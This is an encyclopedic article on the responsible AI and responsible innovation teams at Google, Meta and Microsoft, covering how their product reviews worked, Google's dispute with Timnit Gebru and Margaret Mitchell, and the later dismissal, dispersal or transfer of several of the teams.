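# Corporate responsible innovation and responsible AI teams, and their disbanding

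## What the teams did and what power they had

Responsible innovation teams and responsible AI teams work inside technology companies, where they look for the harms a product might do and try to reduce them. Google, Meta and Microsoft built up the best-known ones from about 2018, with members from law, philosophy, social science, design and engineering. Some reviewed products before launch, some coached designers, and one mostly wrote research papers. Within about six years the companies had closed, split or moved several of the teams, and Google had parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI research team. Critics see these events as a sign of capture, in which people whose job is to study or check an industry come to depend on it and serve its interests. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what power the teams had to begin with.

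### Two senses of responsible innovation

The phrase "responsible innovation" is older than the company teams. Scholars of science policy use it to mean steering research and technology by anticipating effects and involving the people affected. The most cited version, published by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten in 2013, has four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking early about social and ethical effects. Reflexivity means an institution examines its own commitments and the limits of its knowledge. Inclusion means bringing the public and other outsiders into the discussion. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course because of what they say or what researchers learn.

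Companies used the name "responsible innovation" for something narrower. Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes her team's job as putting the company's AI Principles into operation so that its products have "fair and ethical outcomes". Google wrote those principles itself, and most of the reviewers were its own employees. This version keeps anticipation fairly well and inclusion much less well, although Google did hire outside human rights consultants for some reviews. Responsiveness is the hardest to keep, because a team can foresee a harm and still lack the authority to change the product.

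### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, during a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to help analyse footage from military drones. In April about 4,000 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to pull out. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen resignations followed, along with a petition from more than 1,000 academics. Google decided not to renew the contract but planned to keep working until it expired in 2019.

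The protest did not start the drafting. In Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company dates the first work on an "ethical charter" to 2017. But Pichai had promised the protesters clearer policies, and the principles were his answer. In the post that announced them, Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". AI, in summary, should:

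1. benefit society, by a margin well above the foreseeable risks;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias;
3. be safe in the way engineers build and test it;
4. answer to people, who can give feedback, appeal and keep control;
5. have privacy built into its design;
6. meet high standards of scientific excellence;
7. go to uses that fit these principles.

Google also named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

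- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

These exclusions are looser than they look. The one on overall harm has a balancing clause, under which Google may go ahead if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", and that Google had not specified the surveillance norms it meant. Pichai also kept open military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. So somebody had to decide, project by project, what the words required. (Google rewrote the principles in February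 2025.)

### Google's two groups

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known internally as RESIN, reviewed projects against the AI Principles. Gennai founded it in 2018. A separate Ethical AI team did research under Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over the company's handling of that research. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google then put its responsible AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak.

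Model cards are one of the clearer cases of ethics research changing ordinary practice at Google. Mitchell and Gebru co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced these short documents, which state what a model is for and how well it performs in fairness tests. By 2022, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), reviewers consistently asked teams with a new model or dataset to publish a card of this sort.

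### How a RESIN review worked

One of Google's published cases shows the steps. A research group had written a paper on a text-to-speech system that needed heavy training only once and could then adapt to a new setting with much less data.

Any employee could request a review. The reviewers also searched the pipeline of research papers, products and customer deals for projects with heightened risk, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). They then identified the principles relevant to the project and searched earlier cases for precedents. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for a Japanese ministry, likened this to case law.

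Reviewers then weighed benefit against harm. The framework that Google described in 2022 defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to count the harm of *not* launching, for instance when a medical tool would reach patients who have no specialist. The formula looks more exact than it can have been, since there is no unit for measuring the magnitude of a harm such as stereotyping. For the speech system, reviewers weighed the benefit to people who had lost their voices against the danger that someone might imitate a voice to deceive people or get past a voice lock. They also asked whether the system copied some accents, ages or genders more easily than others.

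The reviewers could then ask for tests, bring in outside experts and propose changes. When Google Cloud wanted to sell a tool that recognises celebrities in video, the company commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility. The product team adopted the assessment's recommendations, including a narrow definition of "celebrity", access for vetted customers only, and a way for celebrities to opt out.

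Each review ended in approval, approval with recommendations, or a demand for more thorough rework. RESIN's central reviewers decided ordinary cases. Cases that could affect several products went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives who could order big changes or stop a project. In the speech case, Google let the researchers publish because the method needed high-quality recordings and listeners could still tell the imitation from the speaker. It withheld the models and the code for making them from arbitrary recordings (Google, *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, 2019). After several similar reviews, the council made this restriction a company-wide rule.

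RESIN began with half a dozen full-time staff. Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. WIRED's January 2024 article, the fullest account of the team, put its size at about 30 people. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reported more than 500 reviews for the year, over twice the number for the year before, most of them about putting generative AI into products. If 30 people had done all of those reviews without help, each would have handled about 17. Some products went through many reviews. LaMDA, an experimental chatbot model, had gone through eleven by late 2022. Most reviews ended in approval, provided the product team adopted the reviewers' suggestions.

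### What the reviews stopped, and what they did not

Some reviews led Google to withhold a technology. In 2018 it declined to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service, and in 2022 it held back Imagen, a model that makes images from text. Reviewers had seen the risk of deepfakes and pornographic images, and at first Google blocked Imagen from generating images of people, even for employees. Researchers then used 20,000 synthetic faces to check that a filter could catch photorealistic ones, and Google relaxed the ban. It still did not release the model, in part because early tests showed a bias towards lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes about professions.

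Google's executives and its cloud division also turned down projects. According to a Reuters report in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), the executive council held back new services that read emotions from faces, because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. In October 2020, a Google Cloud committee of about 20 people voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, in a market that the division thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. These refusals are evidence that the review system as a whole was not just for show, but they are weaker evidence of RESIN's own power, because other bodies made both decisions.

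More often, a review changed a detail. Google tested its chatbot, Bard, for situations in which users might mistake it for a human. In response, the company limited Bard's use of personal pronouns for itself and its claims to be human, a modest change that reached every user.

In 2021 Google wrote that it "encouraged" employees to use the AI Principles process, while a privacy council reviewed all projects. Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's deals and releases, and AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which carried the Bloomberg report. By the end of 2023 Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects. The employees' account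 and Google's later statement may both have been accurate when made, since the company was folding the principles into its general pre-launch checks that year. But WIRED reported in January 2024 that most product teams did not have to seek RESIN's review.

Gennai's team reviewed Bard before it launched, but the review was not binding. In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gennai told the team that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. She said products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness. In March 2023, her reviewers wrote that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the reviewers, but she said she added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose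 a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards.

All of these decision-makers worked for Google. In March 2019, the company announced an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to "consider complex challenges" and offer a range of perspectives (Google, 2019). The council could only advise. Google dissolved it a little over a week later, after employees petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

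### Meta's advisers

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had roughly two dozen people. Margaret Gould Stewart, a design executive at the company, said in 2021 that the team helped product groups foresee harm while they could still change the design. In the best-known example, the team advised against a Facebook Dating filter that would have let people sort possible partners by race.

A filter like that would have worked as intended, and some users would have wanted it. An engineer checking for bugs would have no reason to object, and neither would a lawyer checking how the company stores data. The objection would have to come from someone whose job is to ask how the feature affects the people it filters out. But the team only gave advice, and the product group made the decision.

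### Microsoft's translators

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and a Sensitive Uses panel ruled on risky products. The panel spent more than two years reviewing software that could copy a voice from a short sample, and in February 2021 allowed its full release on condition that Microsoft verified the speaker's consent. The ethics and society team helped designers apply the rules. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers.

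Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former employee who recalled that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed designers how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed. One of its tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms an AI product might do and discussed them during its development. The team published the game as part of a toolkit that anyone could use.

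The team applied this method to a live product in its memo on Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written prompts. Testers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, gave images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". OpenAI had also changed its terms to give users full ownership of what they made, and the team thought it "ethically suspect" to tell users that they owned a near copy of somebody else's work. The team proposed that Microsoft either block the names of living artists in prompts or set up a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the name.

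Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither remedy and launched the tool in test countries anyway, in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, because the company could have made other changes. In the reply that Platformer printed, Microsoft did not name the changes or claim to have adopted either remedy, so it did not dispute the employees' specific claim.

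The memo warned of complaints from artists, bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand. The team may well have cared more about the artists than about the brand, but it could not order a change, so it had to give reasons that would persuade the people who could.

### How the teams compare

Review was mandatory only in some areas. At Google it covered Cloud's products and deals, research papers, some sensitive subjects and later, according to the company, generative AI. Platformer's sources said Microsoft's ethics and society team offered guidance, but products did not have to pass a review by the team. Meta's team had a similar role in the Facebook Dating case.

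Senior leaders held the power to block a launch. RESIN came closest to having it, since its reviewers could decide ordinary cases, but senior leaders could launch a product over their objections, as they did with Bard. The Ethical AI team had no say over launches, and Google reviewed its researchers' papers before publication.

All four were central teams, working outside the groups that built the products, and each answered to executives who also had other goals. In 2022 RESIN moved into Google's Office of Compliance and Integrity, some distance from the product divisions. The Ethical AI team was in the research organisation. Meta's team reported to Stewart, whose field was product design. Microsoft's ethics and society team was part of the AI organisation, whose vice-president, John Montgomery, was also under orders to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. This put Microsoft's team closest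 to the product work, but also made it the most vulnerable to a change in its boss's priorities.

The teams differed most in how much of their work outsiders could read. Publishing was the Ethical AI team's job. Google issued yearly reports on its reviews, but it chose which cases to describe, and the reports don't include a full list of refusals or a count of how often product teams ignored the advice. Microsoft's team released its toolkit, but its warning about Bing Image Creator became public only when Platformer reported on the memo, months after the product had launched.

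## How Google parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

The Ethical AI team worked mostly through its papers, so Google's review of every paper before publication gave managers power over much of the team's work. Gebru's departure in late 2020 followed a dispute over one paper. Google dismissed Mitchell eleven weeks later and gave a different reason.

### How Google approved papers in 2020

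Google's standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Three employees said that in June 2020 the company added a review for "sensitive topics". According to the Reuters report *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Business Recorder, 2020), Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. The list had dozens of other subjects, including the oil industry, China, Covid-19 and bias in Google's own services, which was an obvious subject for the Ethical AI team.

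Reuters described three papers that changed under review. One was about recommendation systems, the kind YouTube uses, and its draft raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide "the real challenges". The published version said that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the researchers had removed every reference to Google products. In another paper, the researchers softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate. The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The researchers removed a passage on the legal risks, but Google let them publish the finding.

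### What the Stochastic Parrots paper argued

Gebru wrote the disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), with Mitchell, three other Google researchers, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. The paper asked whether language models, software trained to predict words from the text around them, could be too big. These models were growing fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.6 trillion. The paper drew on earlier research and included no new experiments.

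"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the environmental cost of large language models. It cited an estimate that training a single model while automatically searching for its best design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It argued that the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives, were unlikely to benefit from models built mainly for English.

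The next problem was that a huge collection of training text from the web is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men. Filtering could reduce diversity further. The builders of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual terms, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a team could afford to document.

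"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" because it learns which words tend to go together but has no access to what they mean. Readers nevertheless take fluent text to be somebody's considered statement. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

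*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* urged researchers to weigh the costs before building a model and to look for alternatives to ever larger models. This was awkward for Google, which already used its language model BERT in search. But Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the tone was mild enough that Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and that an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

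### From approval to departure

Gebru told Google's communications department about the paper. She also told Jeff Dean, the head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, Vice reported. She and her co-authors then submitted it to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for this kind of work.

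On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia had a document listing the paper's supposed faults, but she told Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, to read it aloud to Gebru and not to send it. According to Gebru's notes, the complaints were that the paper handled its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the dangers. The document did not propose specific edits. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response, in which she asked how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that she had done as instructed.

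Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. If Google refused, she would leave once she had had time to settle her team.

The other email went to an internal list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed the Ethical AI team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, "because it doesn't make a difference", and to look for ways to pressure Google's leaders, including from outside the company. She described the order to retract her paper as silencing "marginalized voices".

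Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not accept the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, who was on holiday, found the email after one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

### Fired or resigned

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Dean gave the company's case in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers from several departments, he said, then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He said Gebru had told Google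 she would leave unless it named everyone consulted, and that Google respected "her decision to resign".

Neither side disputes that Gebru made a conditional offer to leave. She wanted to leave at a later date, but Google ended her employment immediately, citing her conduct. According to Vice, California law treats workers as fired if they give notice with a date and their employer then ends the job immediately. That rule may not fit exactly, because Gebru had not set a date. Still, "fired" is the better word for what happened on 2 December, because she had only threatened to resign when Google ended her employment.

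The dates support Dean on the two-week rule. But according to figures published by Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that campaigned for Gebru, most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent after it. If the figures are right, managers often tolerated late submissions, and lateness alone does not explain an order to retract.

Dean's complaint about missing research is harder to check. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, so they did not share his view of its quality. The published version mentions several ways of shrinking models and saving energy. But the dates on some references show that its authors were still revising in January 2021, so the October draft may have had the gap Dean described. Authors can usually fix such a gap with a few paragraphs, and Gebru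 had asked what to change.

The emails do not show who first objected to the paper or why managers would not negotiate. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia made the final decision. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. According to Simonite, Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company. One employee said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with responsible AI groups that had closer ties to the product teams.

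Gebru blamed a combination of racism, sexism and censorship for her departure. She had clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees for most of her two years at Google, and she told MIT Technology Review that December that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper".

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that discrimination played a part in Gebru's removal. Simonite's sources inside Google said she wrote a script to search her company Gmail account for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google suspended her and locked her out of its network, saying she had triggered a security system. The company dismissed her on 19 February.

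Google fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021, and she tweeted "I'm fired." Google told Axios that she had repeatedly broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had taken "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). The company said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had dismissed her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

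Mitchell may have broken a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination, and Google may have enforced the rule more strictly because she was a public critic. In its statement, Google did not identify the documents or say whose data she had taken, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have fired another employee for the same breach. Google did not cite the Stochastic Parrots paper, which Mitchell co-wrote, as a reason for firing her.

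### Protest, resignations and the published paper

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition calling Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review. The remaining members of her team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding an apology and her reinstatement. They also wanted Kacholia removed from their chain of command, according to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). Some outside academics refused to review Google's papers, and the conference that had accepted Gebru's paper dropped Google as a sponsor.

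The paper came out there in March 2021 with four names on it. Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", and the other three Google authors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are not listed, so Google got part of what Kacholia had asked for. Bender (2022) credits the three in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides.

David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over its treatment of Gebru. Bengio left for Apple. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) reported that Gebru opened an independent institute, Distributed AI Research, in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. Two members of her old team, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, joined her there two months later.

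### Croak's reorganisation and the promise to double staff

On 18 February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced that Marian Croak would lead its responsible AI research groups. Croak, a vice-president of engineering, had shown an interest in the Stochastic Parrots paper before the dispute. She reported to Dean, and Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, according to Grant and Bass. Croak said she wanted people in a divided field to talk "in a more diplomatic way".

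Dean told staff that an inquiry into Gebru's exit was over and that he was sorry Google had not handled it "with more sensitivity". Progress on diversity would now count in senior executives' performance reviews, which partly addressed Gebru's complaint that leaders were not accountable. But papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, a Google source told Simonite. Simonite reports no change that would give authors the names of their reviewers, which Gebru had asked for.

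In May 2021 Croak promised to double the AI ethics research staff to 200, without setting a date. That implies about 100 people at the start, far more than the dozen or so in the Ethical AI team, so Google could have kept the promise without replacing the group it had lost. A year later the company would not give Tech Brew a headcount or a timetable for its article *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*. Croak said the teams were still growing, while Hanna, who had left that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Without a headcount, outsiders could not check either claim. Hanna also called the review of papers "arbitrary", saying the results depended on the reviewer. Google would not say whether it had changed the review process.

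### How far Google's control reached

The dispute shows how much power Google had over research that criticised its products. Managers could reverse an approval weeks after giving it, keep the objectors' names from the authors, and end the employment of a researcher who would not accept this. They could not stop the paper, because two of its authors worked for a university and copies were already circulating. Trying to stop the paper may even have helped it. Rumman Chowdhury, who then led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told TIME that it had become "essentially canon" in the field.

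Companies do not always use this power. In 2018, while working at Microsoft, Gebru co-wrote a study showing that face-analysis software from Microsoft and IBM did badly on Black women. A product manager questioned her about it, and Microsoft's research lab then promoted press coverage of the study on its homepage. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the Microsoft study found a fault engineers could try to fix, while the Google paper questioned a whole line of development.

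Critics cite Gebru's case as evidence of capture, but a single case cannot show how often Google suppressed research. Dean said the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Nobody outside Google knows how many other papers it blocked, or how many its researchers decided not to write. In April 2021 several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Such disclosures would help readers judge only the papers that companies allowed to be published.

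## How the teams were closed, split or moved

Gebru and Mitchell left Google one at a time, and the company kept their research group. From 2022, Google, Meta and Microsoft closed, split or moved whole teams. Journalists often called this "disbanding", but the word covers three outcomes for the staff. In a dismissal, they lose their jobs. In a dispersal, they move to several other groups in the company, usually ones that build products. In a transfer, the team stays together under a different executive.

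A company that disperses a team keeps its members and their knowledge. But each member then works for a manager with a product to launch, and no group has the sole job of looking for harm. A transferred team can in principle carry on as before, although its new executive sets its budget and priorities. Several teams went through more than one of these changes.

| Date | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
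| June 2022 | Meta, Responsible AI | Transfer to the Social Impact group |
| 2022 | Google, RESIN | Transfer to the Office of Compliance and Integrity |
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Dispersal, with no guarantee of a job for everyone |
| October 2022 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Dispersal of most members |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Dismissal of the remaining members |
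| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Dispersal, after some layoffs earlier that year |
| January 2024 | Google, RESIN | Split, with about 90 percent going to trust and safety |
| April 2024 | Google Research, responsible AI teams | Transfer to Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | Google DeepMind, AI responsibility team | Planned transfer to global affairs |

### Microsoft's team shrinks, then closes

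A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced Microsoft's ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people, to about seven. Most of the others moved to different parts of the company. Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, explained the decision to the team in a meeting. According to audio obtained by Platformer, he said the pressure from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high", and that they wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed".

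One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team worried about the harm that Microsoft's products did to society. He said he didn't think he would, since "the pressures remain the same", and told the staff that they lacked his view of the business. But he assured them that the team was "evolving" and not going away. Product teams would do more of the work, and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities.

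Montgomery was talking to his own staff, so his account is better evidence of Microsoft's motives than a press statement would be. But it isn't obvious how cutting the team would speed anything up, since products did not have to pass its review. He may have wanted the team's engineers and designers to help product groups ship faster. Or he may have thought the team's questions slowed those groups down anyway. Members told Platformer they generally tried to support product development, but that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as the race to release AI tools sped up.

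The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. Montgomery may have meant the assurance he gave in October, but on 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, he told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The dismissals were part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

Microsoft responded that its investment in the work was growing. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that over six years the company had added people in product teams who were "dedicated to ensuring we adhere to our A.I. principles", and had also enlarged the Office of Responsible AI. That period starts around 2017, before most of this work existed, so the statement could be true even if staffing had fallen since 2020.

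Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. The company's 2024 transparency report put the total above 400. The loss of seven people is small compared with those totals, but they include many employees with other duties and do not show how many people were doing the ethics and society team's work with designers.

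Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles across its organisation when she visited some years earlier. But she thought the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. One reason to agree with her is that, without a central team to turn to, an embedded specialist who objects to a launch has to raise the objection with their own manager.

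### Meta moves one team twice and ends another

Meta had a Responsible AI organisation as well as the Responsible Innovation team that advised on Facebook Dating. Responsible AI worked on problems such as bias in the company's models, and until 2022 it was part of a central AI division. In June of that year, Meta announced that it would break up the division and hand its work to the product groups (Meta, 2022). The company said a central organisation had some advantages but made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products.

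That explanation fits most of the moves. The people who built recommendation and advertising systems joined product engineering, and the augmented reality team joined the division that made headsets. Responsible AI, however, went to Social Impact, a group that built tools to help non-profits use Meta's platforms, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. The team survived, but the move brought it no closer to the engineers whose models it examined, so Meta's general argument for decentralising does little to explain its new position.

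In September 2022, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team. Margaret Gould Stewart had set it up in 2018, and a year before it closed she published a post about why she was optimistic about its work. Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's aims. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reported that most of the two dozen or so members would move to other roles, but that the company did not guarantee everyone a new job. Outsiders can't tell how many former members kept looking for harms in their new roles and how many became ordinary product engineers.

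Taylor links the closure to Meta's finances. In July the company had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said teams would shrink. By September its shares had lost more than half their value since the start of the year. The need to save money probably explains the timing, but it explains less well why Meta chose this team, since two dozen salaries are a small saving for a company of that size.

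Meta's Responsible AI team lasted another year. Some of its members lost their jobs earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and in November Meta moved the rest to other teams. Most joined the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February, and others went to AI infrastructure. According to a Reuters report in The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), the company wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products, and they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

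This time, the specialists' new group fit the reason Meta gave for moving them. A spokesperson quoted in Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* said the changes would allow Meta "to better scale to meet our future needs", and the company was expanding its generative AI products. It had begun to release generative AI tools for advertisers in October, and it announced two more, for making video and editing images, the week before news of the break-up came out. A specialist inside the group could raise a problem while engineers were still building the product. But the specialists now answered to the executives who had to release these products, and Meta had no separate Responsible AI team to challenge those executives.

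In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to let software handle up to 90 percent of the risk assessments it carried out before changing its apps. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get a decision at once. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, and that people would still examine new and complicated ones.

These reviews covered privacy and harm to users, and were separate from the Responsible Innovation team's advice. Automation may well suit routine changes, which would otherwise wait for a reviewer with little to add. It suits a case like the Facebook Dating race filter less well, because a questionnaire would catch that problem only if its designers had already thought to ask about it.

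### Google splits RESIN

RESIN stayed together when it moved into the compliance office in 2022. In January 2024 Gennai left suddenly, and Google split the group. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that about 90 percent of the staff went to trust and safety, the organisation that fights abuse of Google's services. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reported that the other 10 percent stayed in RESIN, which means roughly three people.

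No layoffs were reported. Most of the staff were transferred within the global affairs division, which included both RESIN's old office and trust and safety. But the team lost experience when Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, left for a job at Salesforce in the same month that Gennai left.

Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said that the reorganisation would strengthen responsible AI work across the company by bringing it into an established trust and safety programme. BTW Media reported that he would not say how Google would manage RESIN's work. Employees were unsure who would review projects against the AI Principles. This mattered more than the move itself because RESIN's reviewers had asked whether a product should launch at all, while people who fight abuse spend much of their time on what users do with a product after launch.

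Google writes in its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) that its AI launches "undergo expert reviews" to confirm that they meet its standards. Some form of review therefore continued after the team ended, but people outside Google cannot tell whether the new reviews are as strict as the old ones.

Three months after the split, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He confirmed that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He wrote that the two moves would make it clearer who was accountable at each stage of development.

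Pichai also wrote that Google was standardising the launch requirements for AI features. This could matter more than either transfer, because many product teams had been free to skip RESIN's review. A demanding standard that applied to all of them would close that gap. But he presented the whole reorganisation as a way to work faster. He ended the memo by reminding employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He had published the AI Principles six years earlier, during a dispute of that kind.

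### Google drops its pledges on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy, which had included its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The company instead promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would try to reduce harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias.

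James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in a post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together, including on national security.

Google's old list had gaps, but a reviewer could cite its promise not to pursue any project whose main purpose was to injure people, whatever the benefits. Under the new text, a reviewer who objects to a weapon has to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits or that it would violate international law. Both arguments are harder to win against an executive who wants the contract.

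Google has since taken on more military work. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named it among eight companies with agreements on the use of AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company and says Hassabis insisted that the AI Principles "haven't changed". That can be true only if Hassabis meant the 2025 version. It is harder to say whether the agreement would have broken the 2018 version, because Pichai still allowed several kinds of military work at that time.

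### DeepMind's responsibility team and the lobbyists

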